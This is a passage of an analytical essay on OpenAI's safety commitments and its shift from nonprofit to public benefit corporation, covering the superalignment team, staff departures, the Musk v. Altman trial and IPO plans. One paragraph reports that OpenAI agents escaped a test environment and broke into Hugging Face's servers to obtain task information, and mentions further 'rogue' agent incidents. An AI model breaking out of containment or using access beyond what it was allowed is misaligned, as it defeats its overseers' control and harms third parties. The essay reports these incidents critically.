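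OpenAI's largest public commitment to the control problem came in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2017 paper. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than one year into the four-year pledge, so the low share does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But it was at most a tenth of what OpenAI had promised, and it is the strongest evidence that safety did not come first, because it concerns resources rather than people's impressions.

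Leike resigned that month and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). Leike had not taken part in the AMA, and the participants who left made milder statements. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, left the same month as Leike to work on a personally meaningful project, which turned out to be a new company, Safe Superintelligence. In his farewell message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Schulman moved to the rival laboratory Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and return to hands-on technical work. He said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. He left Anthropic six months later.

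Of the seven people at the AMA, only Brockman and Zaremba remain at OpenAI. The reasons that two of the others gave in public for leaving don't strongly support the view, common among critics, that the departures were a judgment on the company's safety record. But farewell messages are usually polite, and both men had colleagues and probably shares to think about.

OpenAI responded to the criticism by forming another committee. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, noted that this came only weeks after the company had dismantled the safety team, and Altman was again a member. That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It could stop the release of a model over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*. This was much closer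 to what the Reddit user had asked about more than eight years earlier.

Kolter testified for OpenAI on 12 May 2026 that, in his experience, the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. His committee reviews safety decisions, so he was well placed to know, but he was also partly assessing his own work. He had joined the board in August 2024, so his experience does not cover the superalignment team or Leike's complaint. The 200 include people who work on policy, guardrails and investigations of misuse, so the figure is a poor guide to how many are trying to solve the problem of the robot with a learned reward.

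Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of AI laboratories' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now". He speaks for himself, not for OpenAI. His appointment shows that the organisation will give a seat to someone who thinks its main activity is too dangerous to continue at present, but not whether it will listen to him.

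The user who asked Brockman about openness had also asked how well OpenAI's culture would recognise signs of danger. That question went unanswered, but events in 2026 partly answered it. In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task. In September it reported six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical", but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after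 they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

Publishing these cases was embarrassing for OpenAI but useful to everyone else, and it fits Brockman's promise of transparency. The delays suggest that OpenAI was slow to recognise or admit danger. It had been talking about models with strong hacking abilities since February, and Stratechery's interviewer pressed Brockman on why it had not used one to check whether its own test environment was secure. Brockman replied that there had been a barrier around the agents, and that earlier models would have found far fewer weaknesses. OpenAI's response was substantial but came after the break-in. Brockman said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers onto securing its own systems, and that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

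In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI had brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers wrote that the company's handling of the matter might discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

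OpenAI didn't say what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissing them was fair. The two accounts may be compatible, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside investigator. If so, the dispute is over whether OpenAI should have cared more about the breach or the attempt to help.

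## The nonprofit and the mission: what was fixed and what could change

The AMA's introduction, as Futurism prints it, described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". When Brockman named OpenAI's one immutable goal, he repeated the introduction's wording of the mission but left out that clause. Freedom from financial pressure was therefore presumably one of the tactics, which could change.

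Brockman probably didn't leave the clause out with a future company in mind. Nobody in the selection asked whether OpenAI might stop being a nonprofit, and his examples of tactics all concerned openness. But a reader had little reason to think the legal form could change, since the founders had put it in their first line. The founding documents were firmer. According to FindLaw's *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*, a court order from January 2026, they stated that OpenAI would not be "organized for the private gain of any person".

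On 20 November 2015, co-chair Musk told Altman in a private email, which OpenAI published in 2024, that OpenAI's structure didn't seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

### What the nonprofit could afford

OpenAI's case for changing its form starts with money. Brockman and Altman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", as OpenAI quotes him, and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide. The nonprofit eventually received roughly $130 million, about 13 per cent of the $1 billion announced. Musk gave about $38 million of that, including $12.7 million for office rent. Brockman also fell short, admitting at the trial that he never paid the $100,000 he had offered in 2015 to help attract other donors, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30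 billion stake* (2026).

Meanwhile, competing had become more expensive, as Sutskever explained to Musk in June 2017. A large cluster of computers had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to run one experiment across hundreds of processors, so it could be 100 times larger and take about the same time. The smallest cluster that could compete was therefore 10 to 100 times bigger than before.

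A month later he asked for 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, which would have used most of the $20 million a year Musk was then giving. He expected spending to grow exponentially after that, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI. Microsoft alone has since invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI.

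These figures are strong evidence that donations could not have paid for frontier research, but they don't show that the mission required OpenAI to do it. A nonprofit could have kept to the research it could afford, or worked only on safety. The founders believed that somebody had to counterbalance Google and that a laboratory without the best results would have no influence over how AGI arrived. People who accept that reasoning will see the nonprofit form as an obstacle to the mission, while others will think OpenAI gave up part of its promise to join a race.

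### The talks of 2017

Brockman's notes of a meeting on 13 July 2017, eighteen months after the AMA, record Musk saying that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should remain a research nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and become a government project at some later date.

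The talks failed over control. Musk wanted more than half the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Five days later Sutskever wrote, for himself and Brockman, that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he felt he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

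This history undermines the position of Musk, who later sued to defend a nonprofit that he had been ready to put under a company of his own. But Sutskever's email is also awkward for him and Brockman. In it they admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't objected to Musk's control sooner. The nonprofit was supposed to remove that financial pressure, but they were feeling it even before OpenAI had shareholders.

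Musk's lawyers later obtained Brockman's private journal. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself what would take him, financially, to $1 billion. On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a benefit corporation. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice to be making the billions.

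OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts from the notes, which help Brockman on one point. Musk had asked him and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving Musk two more board seats and promising not to leave for some time. Brockman was working out why they shouldn't make a promise they might break, which is poor evidence that he lied. The notes also list a well-funded nonprofit as their second choice, ahead of quitting. OpenAI's post does not address the lines about $1 billion and making the billions.

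Brockman was more reassuring to Musk's side than in his own journal. He told Musk's aide Shivon Zilis that he would like to continue with the nonprofit. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit", as part of keeping the moral high ground, which he called its biggest tool. Neither statement was a commitment, so each was true as worded, but together they gave a misleading picture of what he preferred. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in the January 2026 order that the journal could be read as suggesting an intent to deceive, although at that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.

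### The capped-profit company

Musk left the board in February 2018. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. It was a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and staff could earn returns up to a limit and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. FindLaw gives the terms of Microsoft's investment.

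| Year | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

A cap that grows by 20 per cent a year doubles in less than four years, so the 2023 cap would have restrained Microsoft less and less. When OpenAI LP began, the cap for the whole company was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive its residual share only after investors and staff had reached that cap.

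OpenAI announced the change publicly, as Brockman had promised on Reddit. Altman also sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, with the assurance that investors "should never expect a profit". But the judge saw no evidence that Altman told Musk how high the cap was, or told him that OpenAI had moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the new company. Without those two facts, a donor could not tell how much of the nonprofit was left.

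In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no reason to help Musk, and Microsoft later invested in OpenAI, so his email is good evidence that a well-informed person saw the nonprofit form as part of what donors had paid for.

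Recruits relied on it too, though most of those who stayed did well. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost candidates, so the people who came had often accepted less. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports from the trial that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google. By the time of the trial, he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. Brockman, who had invested nothing, acknowledged a stake of about $30 billion. Donors received no shares for their gifts, although OpenAI says it offered Musk some and he declined.

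The people who decided that the mission needed a for-profit company became billionaires through that decision, and a nonprofit exists partly to prevent that kind of conflict of interest. These fortunes don't prove that either man changed OpenAI's structure to get rich, since both could have made a great deal of money elsewhere in 2015.

### November 2023

OpenAI's defence of the new form depended on the nonprofit's board keeping real control. In a draft reply to Musk in October 2022, Altman wrote that the board could even cancel all equity if safety required it. Yet in February of that year he had shared with Microsoft a plan to take formal control away from the nonprofit, partly to reduce "private benefit risk", the legal risk a charity runs when it serves private interests.

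The board tested its control in November 2023 by dismissing Altman. Sutskever testified that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year and had spent months gathering evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception. He called the dismissal a "Hail Mary". Altman returned within days, and a new board took over. Sutskever voted for his return and said he regretted the removal.

Nobody disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but they couldn't make the dismissal last. The staff worked for the subsidiary and were free to leave. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft had made plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary, though he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. The directors' only real alternative to backing down may have been to govern an organisation without its staff or main investor.

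Some of this could have happened at any company whose board removed a popular leader, so the episode is weaker evidence about nonprofits than critics often suppose. It is still evidence against OpenAI's claim that formal control was enough to protect the mission, because a board that cannot dismiss one person is unlikely to be able to cancel everyone's shares.

### The public benefit corporation

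In October 2025 OpenAI converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which Fortune (2025) describes as a more traditional for-profit corporation. The renamed OpenAI Foundation still controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. According to The American Bazaar, the Foundation held 26 per cent at the time, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and staff, former staff and other investors 47 per cent. Any later sale of new shares would reduce these percentages for holders who didn't buy more.

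The value of the Foundation's stake is OpenAI's best evidence that nobody looted the charity. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is well over a thousand times what donors gave. It also makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites a New York Times report. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held. But it had held the new shares for only two months of that year, and it has committed an initial $25 billion to health and to making AI safer.

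But the restructuring also replaced capped claims with ordinary shares, whose returns have no upper limit. For a simplified estimate of what this could cost the Foundation, suppose the old cap was exactly $250 billion, the nonprofit received nothing below it and everything above it, and the Foundation now receives 26 per cent of every dollar paid to owners.

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part at 26 per cent |
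|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new form is better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse if it does spectacularly well. The founders set up OpenAI for the spectacular case, in which the profits from AGI might otherwise go to a few owners, and the cap in the 2019 structure dealt with that case. The calculation leaves out the Foundation's share rights and the caps on later investments. It also assumes that OpenAI would have earned as much with the cap in place. OpenAI could fairly answer that investors would have put in less money, and that a quarter of a large company is worth more than what is left over from a small one.

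The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the Foundation formally controls the company, but that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. That seems right about the company's daily incentives. How much power formal control gives the Foundation will remain uncertain until its directors want something that the other shareholders strongly oppose.

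### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024. At trial he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated assets for their intended purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to move up to $150 billion into the nonprofit, dismantle the for-profit company, and remove Altman and Brockman.

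Whether a trust existed depended on the terms of Musk's donations. Under the rules the judge applied, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it remain open source. OpenAI's lawyers said the donations were unconditional. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

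Brockman testified that the mission had always been his first goal and that Musk was the one who wanted sole control. Sutskever testified that nobody had ever promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he said, which is very close to what Brockman had written on Reddit ten years before. Although Sutskever had $7 billion at stake, he was a more credible witness for OpenAI than Brockman because he had tried to remove Altman and had left to start a rival. But his testimony concerned promises to Musk, so it does not settle what other donors, or a researcher reading the AMA, could reasonably have concluded from the word "non-profit".

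Musk told the court that he could have started OpenAI as a company but chose not to "for the public good". His own conduct weakened that claim. He registered a corporation in 2017, and OpenAI says that early that year he asked it to send a team to help with Tesla's self-driving software. Sutskever and Karpathy both spent significant time on it, and Tesla then hired Karpathy.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

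Musk had three years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong, which put the cut-off in August 2021. According to the Daily Journal, he argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. The $60 billion limit in that deal suggests that it loosened the caps rather than abolishing them. OpenAI pointed instead to the end of his direct donations in 2017 and the creation of the for-profit company in 2019.

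The verdict form covered only timing (The Decoder, 2026). Jurors could have returned this verdict whether they believed that the founders had stolen a charity or that Musk had made a plain gift. The finding gives some support to OpenAI's claim to transparency, since it means that a donor paying attention could have seen enough by August 2021 to sue. It doesn't establish whether what he would have seen was lawful.

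Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge expected this to be difficult because the date when the deadline for suing passed was a question of fact. Even a successful appeal would not by itself establish that there had been a trust, and would more likely send the case back to the trial court to decide that question.

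The verdict removed one obstacle to selling shares to the public, which OpenAI had hoped to do in 2026. In September Altman ruled that out, citing concerns about AI safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). In November Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December OpenAI planned to go public in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).
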